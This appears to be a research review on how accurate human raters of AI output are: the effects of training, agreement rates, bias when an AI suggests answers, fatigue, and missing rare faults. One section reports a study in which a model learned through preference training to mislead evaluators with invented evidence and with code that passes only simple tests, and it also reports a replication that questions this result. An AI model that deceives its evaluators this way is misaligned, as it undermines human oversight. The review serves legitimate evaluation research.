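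Exposure is a plausible explanation. Someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts knows that a model wrote them and repeatedly fixes the same phrases, which is much like practice with feedback. The experienced users knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others suspected any fancy word. But there were only five experienced users, and people hired to edit may already have been unusually careful readers.

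More general exposure seems to help much less. Milička and colleagues found that people who used AI often were no better at the task, though the researchers asked about all uses of AI, not just writing. Even in late 2026, the ordinary readers in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recognized only 43.0% of AI-altered posts, compared with 67.3% of human-written ones.

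Skill at detecting one model's writing can also fail to carry over to another's. One of the five experienced users caught 86.7% of the original GPT-4o articles but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the reworded o1-pro articles. This weakness was not visible in the group's majority vote. A project that relies on experienced users should therefore test each of them again whenever the model changes.

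Such people are not necessarily good graders. Most evaluators compare answers that all came from models, so knowing that a model wrote one of them doesn't help them choose. The LinkedIn results also suggest that text that is harder to recognize as AI is not necessarily better. Posts altered by Gemma3:4b, a small Google model, earned lower trust ratings than posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet readers recognized them as AI less often (37.2% against 48.9%). Familiarity with AI clichés could help raters score originality, but it could also lead them to mark down a correct answer because it contains a word such as "crucial".

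### A hundred labels without reasons

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested the effect of labeled examples on a task closer to safety evaluation. Seven computer science graduate students, all familiar with language models, read harmful requests and the reasoning a model wrote out before answering each one. They then predicted whether the final answer would be safe, which usually meant a refusal, or unsafe. One group had 100 examples labeled with the outcome, and the other had only the instructions. Both groups made predictions for the same 60 cases.

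The students with labeled examples had an average accuracy of 0.76, and those without had 0.78, a difference of about one case. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected statistic for more than two raters, was 0.290 with the examples and 0.502 without. With three or four people in each group, these figures can't show that the examples did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Both accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because up to 75% of the answers in the researchers' data were unsafe, and with that balance a person who always predicted "unsafe" would score 0.75.

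The students saw the outcome but not the reason for it, as with the bare gold label for the swimming pool item. In one case, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, then answered anyway. According to interviews after the test, students fell back on surface clues unrelated to safety, such as the length of the reasoning or its transition words. If each student settled on a different false clue, that would also explain why they agreed less.

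The students may not have studied the examples very thoroughly. One estimated that doing so would take at least 12 hours. Another spent more than an hour on them without finding a strategy, and a third found them intuitive enough and never went back to them.

Explanations might not have solved the problem, because the model's reasoning often did not match the answer that followed. Chan and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier on the same 100 examples, using the model's internal activations instead of its text. The classifier did better than both the students and GPT-4.1, so the text apparently lacked some of the useful information. The expert examples that helped Doroudi and colleagues' web searchers showed a method that worked, and an expert can't write such an example for a task with no reliable method. Before building a course, a project should therefore check that somebody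 can do the task well from the material the raters will see.

Unexplained answers did help the Czech participants, but their task was easier to learn from. The passages were short and contained real clues, and participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the correct one. Chan and colleagues' students had a long set of solved cases that they could skim.

### Learning where a model fails

Teaching people when a model is likely to be wrong is closer to what a grader needs. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants, who were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 predicted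 the model's failures better the second time, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88).

The study probably overstates the benefit of the training, because no comparison group repeated the questions without it. The average also hides some large losses. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people applied the warnings to questions where they weren't relevant. Similarly, a rater warned that a model is bad at arithmetic could mark down correct sums, and would need new warnings for the next model.

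Predicting an error is also only part of grading. An earlier study taught people the same descriptions and found that they answered questions no more accurately with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may rightly distrust a model and still not know the answer. For graders, a list of weaknesses is therefore best used to decide which claims to check.

Projects that grade AI replies already use examples with feedback. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond to users with delusions, describes three stages of preparation for its five annotators. In the last stage, they judged several examples and saw the correct answer and a written justification after each one. As with Badawi and colleagues' workshop, there was no untrained group for comparison, so the training's effect on grading is unknown. Results from authorship experiments can't be used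 to estimate that effect or how often raters make mistakes when they grade.

### A video that changed people's preferences

Preparation can also change people's judgments without improving them. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using videos of a simulated self-driving car. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other, for example overtaking a slow car or staying behind it. Before comparing the clips, one group watched a short video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Psychologists call this kind of prior influence *priming*.

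People who watched a video of the car crashing preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who watched it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who watched no video, so it is unclear which video caused the difference. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 people recruited, and included only answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

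Both groups' preferences were labels for training the car, so which were better depends on how well the car will drive after training. Overtaking is a good habit for a skilled driver, but it is dangerous for a car that will copy it badly.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated labelers who held different beliefs about how often an agent would move at random. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 when the labelers knew this, but 3.47 when they believed it would do so half the time. An agent that did move at random half the time scored −7.36 with accurate labelers and −8.45 with labelers who believed it never did. Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents tested. A priming video therefore improves preference labels if it makes people's beliefs about the system more accurate, and can make the labels worse if it misleads them.

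*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes training people to choose the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. The algorithm will then interpret their labels correctly, which can make the labels more useful even if the people are no better at telling good behavior from bad. The research mostly concerns sequences of actions, as in driving or games, and the choice of assumption matters much less for single chatbot answers.

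Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation by whether the demonstrations are representative. They recommend showing labelers unfiltered samples of the current system's behavior, including its failures. For a chatbot, that would mean giving new raters a random selection of its answers. Showing them only its worst mistakes would probably also make them more cautious, but would give them a false idea of how often the chatbot goes wrong.

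## How accurate evaluators of AI output are

A training course can only help if it removes errors that evaluators make. Researchers have looked for those errors by measuring how often evaluators agree and by giving them items with known answers. Nearly all the people in these studies were judging AI output or an AI's suggestions, so the results apply to evaluators more directly than results from studies of students do. But none of the studies tested a training course, so we can only infer how training would affect these errors.

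### How often evaluators agree

In an early OpenAI project, labelers and researchers each picked the best of four outputs. Labelers agreed with researchers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task, while researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). For a follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions and gave them feedback. Labelers now compared two summaries at a time and agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs.

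Some of that rise comes from the format, since guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. Correcting for chance, on the assumption that guesses would fall evenly, makes the projects easier to compare:

| | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47 | (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46 |
| Labelers with researchers | 0.17 or 0.28 | 0.54 |

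The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, so the second task was probably no easier, but the labelers agreed with the researchers much more in the second project. This is the most encouraging sign in the early work that preparation helps, although the second group of labelers may simply have been better.

There is less evidence that screening helps. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that labelers who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while labelers from the same vendors who had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's workers, who were not filtered by agreement, matched the researchers' choices about 63% of the time.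 The two companies' labelers judged different material, so the difference in these figures doesn't show that either company prepared people better.

Recent figures vary far more. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether a reply broke a stated rule. In *UDHRBench* (2026), the two people who had written a set of human rights questions graded models' answers on a three-level scale. Three annotators in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compared outputs under a protocol with four criteria. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers graded chatbot replies, and for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

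| | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| *UDHRBench* | 81.9% | 0.80 |
| *Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 70% unanimous among three | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Not given | 0.32 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 0.12 |

The statistics differ slightly, so small gaps in the last column mean little. The large gap could come from the questions, because applying a stated rule takes less personal judgment than rating persuasiveness. It could also come from the annotators, because a few who know a project well have more in common than hundreds of strangers.

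### Why they disagree

An agreement statistic counts all disagreements the same way, whatever their cause. Suppose two raters choose different answers to the swimming club member's question. They may have different values, with one preferring a friendly answer and the other a short one. Both may have noticed that an answer works out the length of the closure from its dates, but disagree about whether the rules, which are unclear, allow this. Or one rater may have made a mistake and overlooked the promise to extend memberships.

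Raters often differ in values or taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets. Raters often disagreed about how a response should be organized, about matters of personal taste, and about whether or how a model should have refused a request. Coyne's distinction implies that training raters to agree on these points is an improvement only if the designers are entitled to decide them.

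*Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation in ratings, which follows a pattern, from random variation. Slips are usually random. Always picking the shorter answer is systematic, but the rater may sincerely prefer shorter answers or may have misread the guidelines. A project can usually find out which by asking the rater why.

Unclear rules have to be settled before anyone can teach them. A common source of confusion is asking raters for a single verdict on two qualities that conflict, such as helpfulness and safety. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time on one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Separating the questions improved agreement modestly without requiring raters to change their judgment.

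Settling on a rule can also make raters agree more often without improving their agreement beyond chance. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators read 120 records of an AI agent serving airline and retail customers. They had the same policy document, but in only 65% of cases did they agree on whether the agent had followed it. They then met, decided to judge only the final outcome and ignore missteps that the agent had corrected, and independently judged the cases again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at 0.31. Both annotators had become more willing to answer "compliant", so they would have agreed on about 63% of cases by chance.

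### Answers that sound right

Measuring how often evaluators are wrong requires items with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for one. The readers had three minutes per question, although a typical passage would take about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed.

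In one version of the experiment, the readers misjudged 42.9% of the model's answers before its preference training and 58.5% afterward, which is worse than guessing. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, without becoming more accurate. Ten students who had ten minutes to check each computer program also made more mistakes, misjudging 31.3% of the programs before the model's training and 45.7% after it. They usually tried only two or three simple tests per program, and the trained model wrote faulty programs that passed such tests.

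A later attempt to replicate the result casts doubt on what caused it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the passages at all. Because a model trained this way could hardly learn to answer correctly, it learned to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised that model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

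They did not repeat the human evaluations. The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary preference training makes a model misleading, but its measurements of the evaluators are still valid. The evaluators accepted persuasive wrong answers in about two out of three cases when they had very little time.

### Growing surer of a wrong answer

More time may not be enough to make evaluators accurate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 a question to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. One question offered two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed by a single word. The freelancers first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question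 online. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; the actual figure was 75%.

The freelancers' final accuracy averaged 73% or 74%, depending on their group. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75% and caught no errors. On average, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong and even when they could earn $15 for each correct judgment. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency of people to look for and favor evidence for what they already believe. An argument for a wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and a person who looks those up can be reassured without testing the false one.

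The research helped somewhat, because the freelancers moved toward the AI's answer less when it was wrong. Their unfamiliarity with the subjects may also explain part of the result, since someone who knows no surgery can find misleading evidence even without seeing an AI's answer. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. This is only weak evidence that seeing the AI's answer first held good researchers back, because the group was so small.

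Half the freelancers received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they investigate, but they did no better than the rest. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might have helped.

An earlier experiment by the same team was more promising. 192 people answered four questions each and could talk to a chatbot that was right on three of the four. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the chatbot. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to their overall improvement, but they did better than the other half on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

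### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Many raters now check labels that an AI has proposed. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how the design of this work affects errors by asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them to control the errors in them.

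Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right one. The extra step made people accept more wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but it also made them reject fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, but this difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. The extra step is therefore a problem mainly where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

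Early impressions had no visible effect on accuracy. Some people saw three correct figures first and others saw three wrong ones, but both groups did equally well on the next seven. This is reassuring for anyone worried about the order of items, though three figures may be too few to establish a lasting belief. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy either.

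People who had expressed more negative attitudes to AI in an earlier survey were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so suspicion helped more than it usually would. Where only one suggestion in 20 is wrong, the same suspicion could cause more errors than it prevents.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of these conditions. People caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as a swapped digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the project's rules, such as whether a figure covers the whole company, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen and everyone had seen two examples at the start. Each percentage comes from only a few tables, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but people were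 evidently much better at comparing a number with a table than at deciding whether it was the right kind of number.

### Experts who missed planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied people with much more relevant experience. Twelve university-educated raters, all of whom had taught before, scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. After they discarded unsuitable cases, 26 planted errors remained.

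The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct AI scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Larger errors were easier to notice, but the experts still caught only 55% of the scores that were off by four points, the maximum possible.

The effect of a 10% false-alarm rate depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 AI scores were wrong, experts with these rates would flag 44 of the wrong scores and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so about two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

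The experts rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Keeping a score is the right response to a bad suggestion, and only about 11 of the 312 scores moved toward a planted error. Writing down their own score first may have protected the experts, although it did not protect Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who had much less idea of the answer to begin with. Reluctance to change a score is a weakness, however, when the AI is right and the expert is wrong.

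All 12 experts initially accepted a mistake unrelated to the planted scores. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of cell division, when it happens before division begins. The AI detected the mistake, and one expert wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation. The right answer is less certain for most of the other scores, because a single researcher decided it after reading both the AI's comments and the experts' ratings.

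### Rubrics, preferences and length

Sometimes an evaluator follows the instructions faithfully and the result is still poor. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise preferences by asking 51 practicing lawyers to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had told the AI to produce excellent, good and intermediate versions. For each task, a lawyer either scored three versions with a detailed rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

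The lawyers' preferences matched the intended order in 66.9% of pairs. The rubric scores matched it in 54.2%, and guessing would match it in 50%. Each comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and each rubric score took 4.7. The rubric scores were inaccurate partly because a better and a worse version earned the same number of points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria. Practice with a rubric cannot help a lawyer separate two documents that earn the same points on it.

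Preferences look less impressive once length is taken into account. The better versions were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which version was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of preferences' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, the remaining advantage would be about 6 points, or 56% accuracy, little better than the rubrics.

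That doesn't prove the lawyers were biased, because a thorough legal analysis covers more exceptions and so is often longer. But a lawyer who simply chose the longer document would also have looked fairly accurate, and would have finished quickly. The lawyers chose the same quality level as the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time, and a shared preference for length would raise that figure as easily as shared expertise would.

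### Which errors worked examples could reach

The errors in these studies have at least four likely causes. They overlap, but a project can often tell them apart by changing one condition and seeing whether the error disappears:

| Likely cause | Example | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Experts accept a false statement about DNA | Supply the relevant fact |
| Misunderstood standard | People accept an emissions figure that breaks the rules | Point out the rule that applies |
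| Bias | People grow surer of an AI's wrong answer | Hide the AI's answer until they have judged |
| Lack of time | Readers judge an answer about a passage they can't finish | Remove the time limit |

Worked examples are most likely to help when people misunderstand a standard. The emissions workers could see the rules but often failed to apply them, and an example can show an expert rejecting a figure because it covers only one factory. Those workers had already seen two examples, so a couple of general ones are evidently not enough. Each rule that people often break probably needs its own example, followed by practice on a different table.

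Missing knowledge is much harder to fix with examples. An example about DNA teaches one fact, but the next video may contain an error about enzymes. Projects need to hire people who know the subject or give raters reliable sources. An example could still teach raters to say "I can't judge this", as one of the 12 experts did. *HumanAgencyBench* suggests that its crowd workers may have lacked either knowledge or time, and extra examples would do little to fix either.

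Time limits depend on budget and scheduling. Examples might make checking faster by showing which claim to test first, but they can't make it possible to check a 15-minute passage in three minutes. Giving people more time doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the emissions study, time spent had almost no direct correlation with accuracy, although people who took longer did somewhat better after the researchers controlled for other differences.

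Worked examples are least certain to help with bias. An expert could demonstrate looking for evidence against an answer before evidence for it, or choose a short legal memo over a long one and explain why. Both would teach a method, which is more promising than a warning like those appraisers received about the halo effect. Changes to the task, such as hiding the AI's verdict at first or showing arguments for both sides, don't depend on people remembering a lesson. Nobody has compared these changes with worked examples as ways to reduce bias.

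A test of whether rater training works has to record what the evaluator thinks is wrong with the output. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out that most experiments on overseeing AI check whether people reach the right verdict, but rarely whether they have found the real error. A rater who distrusts every AI suggestion will get credit for rejecting a wrong emissions figure, then reject a correct one for the same reason.

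## Fatigue, session length and attention

A rater who finds an error in a morning test may overlook the same kind of error late in the afternoon. In experiments on AI output, people usually make a few dozen judgments, whereas paid evaluators can work whole days for weeks. Most of the evidence about long stretches of work comes from people who score language tests, mark school exams, label tweets or search for shapes on a screen. Only one of the main studies below, on preference labeling, had people judge AI output.

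### Four problems that can look alike

Evaluators' work can get worse over time for at least four reasons. *Tiredness* builds up with hours of work and eases with rest. It differs from cognitive load, which comes from the item being rated and can be high even when the rater is fresh. *Loss of attention* can happen without tiredness, as when a rater's mind wanders during a dull answer. *Severity drift* is a gradual change in the rater's standard. For example, an answer that earned a 2 in the first week might earn a 1 in the fourth. A rater on *autopilot* gives the usual label without really considering the item.

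If a project mixes gold items into the ordinary work, each problem should leave a different trace:

| Problem | Likely trace |
|---|---|
| Tiredness | Errors of every kind increase with hours worked and fall after a break |
| Loss of attention | Isolated misses of obvious faults, with correct judgments before and after |
| Severity drift | Errors increasingly in one direction, either too harsh or too lenient |
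| Autopilot | Long runs of one label, with errors on gold items that call for another |

You can't tell from accuracy alone whether a rater is tired or is applying the scale wrongly. Suppose two raters each score 100 gold items and get 20 wrong by one point. The first rater's wrong scores are all too low, while the second has ten too high and ten too low. Both are 80% accurate, but the first rater's scores average 0.2 points below the gold scores, and the second's average matches them. The first rater probably needs to review some scored examples, and a rest would do little good.

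Asking raters whether they feel tired isn't a reliable check either. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 first-year university students took SAT batteries lasting 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. They felt more tired in the longer sessions but scored higher on average. Although they were answering questions rather than grading answers, the result is a reason not to assume that a tired rater's work is bad.

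### Scoring for a whole day

Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) tested session length directly in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters when scoring*. Seventy-two raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers to four speaking tasks from the TOEFL iBT, an English test for university applicants. Of these, 5,446 were gold items. The raters worked under four conditions that differed in shift length (total scoring time in a day) and session length (time spent scoring without stopping).

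Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or sessions were, on average, more productive, accurate and consistent than those with longer ones. The most accurate and consistent raters worked six-hour shifts split into three two-hour sessions.

The experiment is good evidence for breaking up a day of scoring, especially as the shorter periods did not make people less productive. But a ranking of conditions doesn't show how many extra errors a longer session causes, and the number may be small because overall accuracy was high. The experiment also doesn't support limiting raters to an hour or two a day, since the best condition was six hours long. Its raters scored short spoken answers, and a long AI-written report might tire a rater sooner.

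*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a much larger study, analyzes 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to gold items during ordinary marking of American school tests. The gold items made up 5% of the work and looked like any other answer. The analysis covers short pieces of writing scored from 0 to 2 and excludes full essays. The raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.15 points. If nearly all the errors were of one point, about 15% of the scores were wrong.

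To qualify, raters had to match the experts on at least seven of ten answers in one of two sets. Raters who did better on this test were slightly more accurate later. Those who missed a score by two points during qualification were later 0.02 points further from the gold scores than otherwise comparable raters, even though they had passed on the other set. Scoring experience, higher degrees and current work as a teacher made no difference to accuracy. The study offers some support for qualification tests, but the differences are small. They might have been larger if the program had also employed people who failed.

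Evening raters were on average 0.012 points further from the gold scores than day raters, equivalent to about 12 extra one-point errors per 1,000 scores. The evening shift lasted 3.75 hours and the day shift 6.5, so longer hours can't explain the difference. Evening raters may have arrived tired from another job. They also chose their own shifts, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Adding shift and location to the statistical model did not improve its overall fit.

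The raters' overall accuracy did not change over the days of the project, but individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day. The analysis measures accuracy as distance from the gold score in either direction, so it can't distinguish a rater who has become harsher from one who has become careless. Differences between the answers accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, and differences between raters for only 3%. A rater may therefore be less accurate one afternoon just because the answers are harder to score.

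### Longer runs and falling agreement

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students labeling about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students, all native speakers, first practiced on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements. They then worked through seven batches of 500, marking each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth.

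The students also began to give the same label to more tweets in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the practice batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the three students showed a clear increase, and both had more runs of five or more. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were labelling on autopilot.

Even a careful rater will sometimes give consecutive tweets the same label. About 15% of tweets in the finished dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If they arrived in random order, two neighbors would share a label 0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43² = 38% of the time, and the average run would be 1 / (1 − 0.38) = 1.6 tweets. A careful rater's average run would therefore fall between the early and late figures, and a batch with more neutral tweets would lengthen everyone's runs. The third student labeled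 the same tweets and showed a weaker trend, which suggests that the tweets weren't the whole cause. A project should compare a rater's average run with the length expected from the mix of labels before concluding that the rater has stopped paying attention.

Labeling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in practice to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

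The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute, 0.80 when they were between a minute and a day apart, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. During the later batches, which coincided with tests and deadlines, the students spread their work over more days. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases alike.

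That explanation fits a gradual decline better than the sudden fall after the first minute. Near-perfect agreement among people working at the same moment might also mean they were talking to each other, although they were supposed to work independently. There were no gold labels to check the work against, so the first batches may have been less accurate than they look. Most of the labeling done close together in time also happened early, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from the effect of weeks of repetitive work.

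### An hour of comparing AI replies

A preference-labeling study seems to point the other way. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked 94 people to rate pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 100 and choose the better one. Each person was assigned 20 pairs, either as text or as audio. The text sessions took 27 minutes on average and the audio sessions took 47. People worked faster over the session, but their average ratings did not change. The researchers concluded that sessions of up to an hour are viable and that longer ones are more efficient without loss of quality.

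The two studies differ too much to contradict each other:

| | Setswana tweets | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose one of five labels | Rate two replies, then choose |
| Work per person | About 3,500 tweets over ten weeks | 20 pairs in one session |
| Measure | Agreement among three people | Average rating and speed |
| Result | Agreement fell | Ratings stayed steady as speed rose |

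Nobody in the preference study worked long enough to reach the point where the students' agreement fell. A steady average is evidence that raters didn't become harsher or more lenient as a group, but it can't show that they were still paying attention, because a rater who gave every reply a 70 would also have a steady average.

In a follow-up, 22 people listened to the earlier conversation as well as the replies, all in a single voice. Ten of them (45%) hardly varied their ratings, compared with only 9% of a similar group that heard a different voice for each speaker. Both groups' sessions lasted about 47 minutes, so session length doesn't explain the difference. Broukhim and colleagues can't tell whether the single voice bored people or the sample was unlucky. The finding is best read as no visible decline in ratings over half an hour of text or three-quarters of an hour of audio. Whether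 accuracy held up is unknown, because preferences had no gold answers.

Researchers can also be too quick to blame fatigue. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had some annotators judge up to 50 tweets for hate speech and then the same tweets for offensive language, while others did the two tasks in the reverse order. Models that predicted offensive language matched the labels less well when annotators had judged offensive language second. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason, but fatigue should also have made the hate speech labels worse when that task came second, and there was no similar pattern for hate speech.

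### When serious faults are rare

Raters checking for dangerous advice may read hundreds of harmless answers before they find any. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

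Applying this to AI grading is an inference, because reading an answer is different from scanning an image. If the 30% figure did apply, raters would miss three of the ten dangerous answers in a batch of 1,000 that contained ten. Overall accuracy would barely show the problem, since a rater who missed all ten could still be right 99% of the time. A project should therefore separately report the share of serious faults that raters catch.

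*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "absent" (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

The shift was larger when people received feedback after every item. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn to expect no target when almost all the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct. This complicates rater training, where feedback after each item is one of the better-supported methods. A sensible compromise would be to give that feedback on a practice set with many faults, and to avoid following it with weeks of messages confirming that an answer was harmless.

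Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback, and widened a category as its members became less common. A rater who seldom sees an abusive reply might start to mark curt ones as abusive, a form of severity drift. When faults are rare, raters may be more likely to miss one hidden in a long answer, such as a wrong dose, and to widen a category with vague limits, such as rudeness. Nobody has tested this distinction on AI output.

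Mind wandering may explain many of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. Mind wandering could account for most of the extra misses among people with rare targets. The researchers did not control when people's minds wandered, and they think rarity probably has some direct effect too. When no target was present, people whose minds had wandered took longer to answer, so software that flags only hurried work would overlook them.

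Few remedies have helped people find rare targets. Wolfe's team tried seven, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The bursts also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 displays containing known targets into 250 ordinary ones, 10% of which contained a target. This raised the overall share of displays with a target to 25%. People found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

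In a second experiment, people searched for two letters. When all the added targets were one letter, people got no better at finding the other. Another experiment suggested that the added targets helped because they made targets seem more common, and that feedback was not essential.

Gold items with serious faults might therefore keep raters looking for faults as well as measure their accuracy, but perhaps only for the kinds of fault included. If every gold item contained an invented fact, raters could still be just as likely to miss a leaked address. The method also takes up a lot of raters' time, since the added displays made up a sixth of the total in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, while gold items made up 5% in the school tests.

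### Breaks, batches and repeated gold items

Based on the TOEFL experiment, two hours is a reasonable starting limit for a session of grading short answers. The experiment is less useful for setting limits on long or technical answers, and people who read harmful material may need to stop earlier because of distress, even if their grading is still accurate. No study has used gold items to compare session lengths for people who grade AI output, or established how long their breaks should be.

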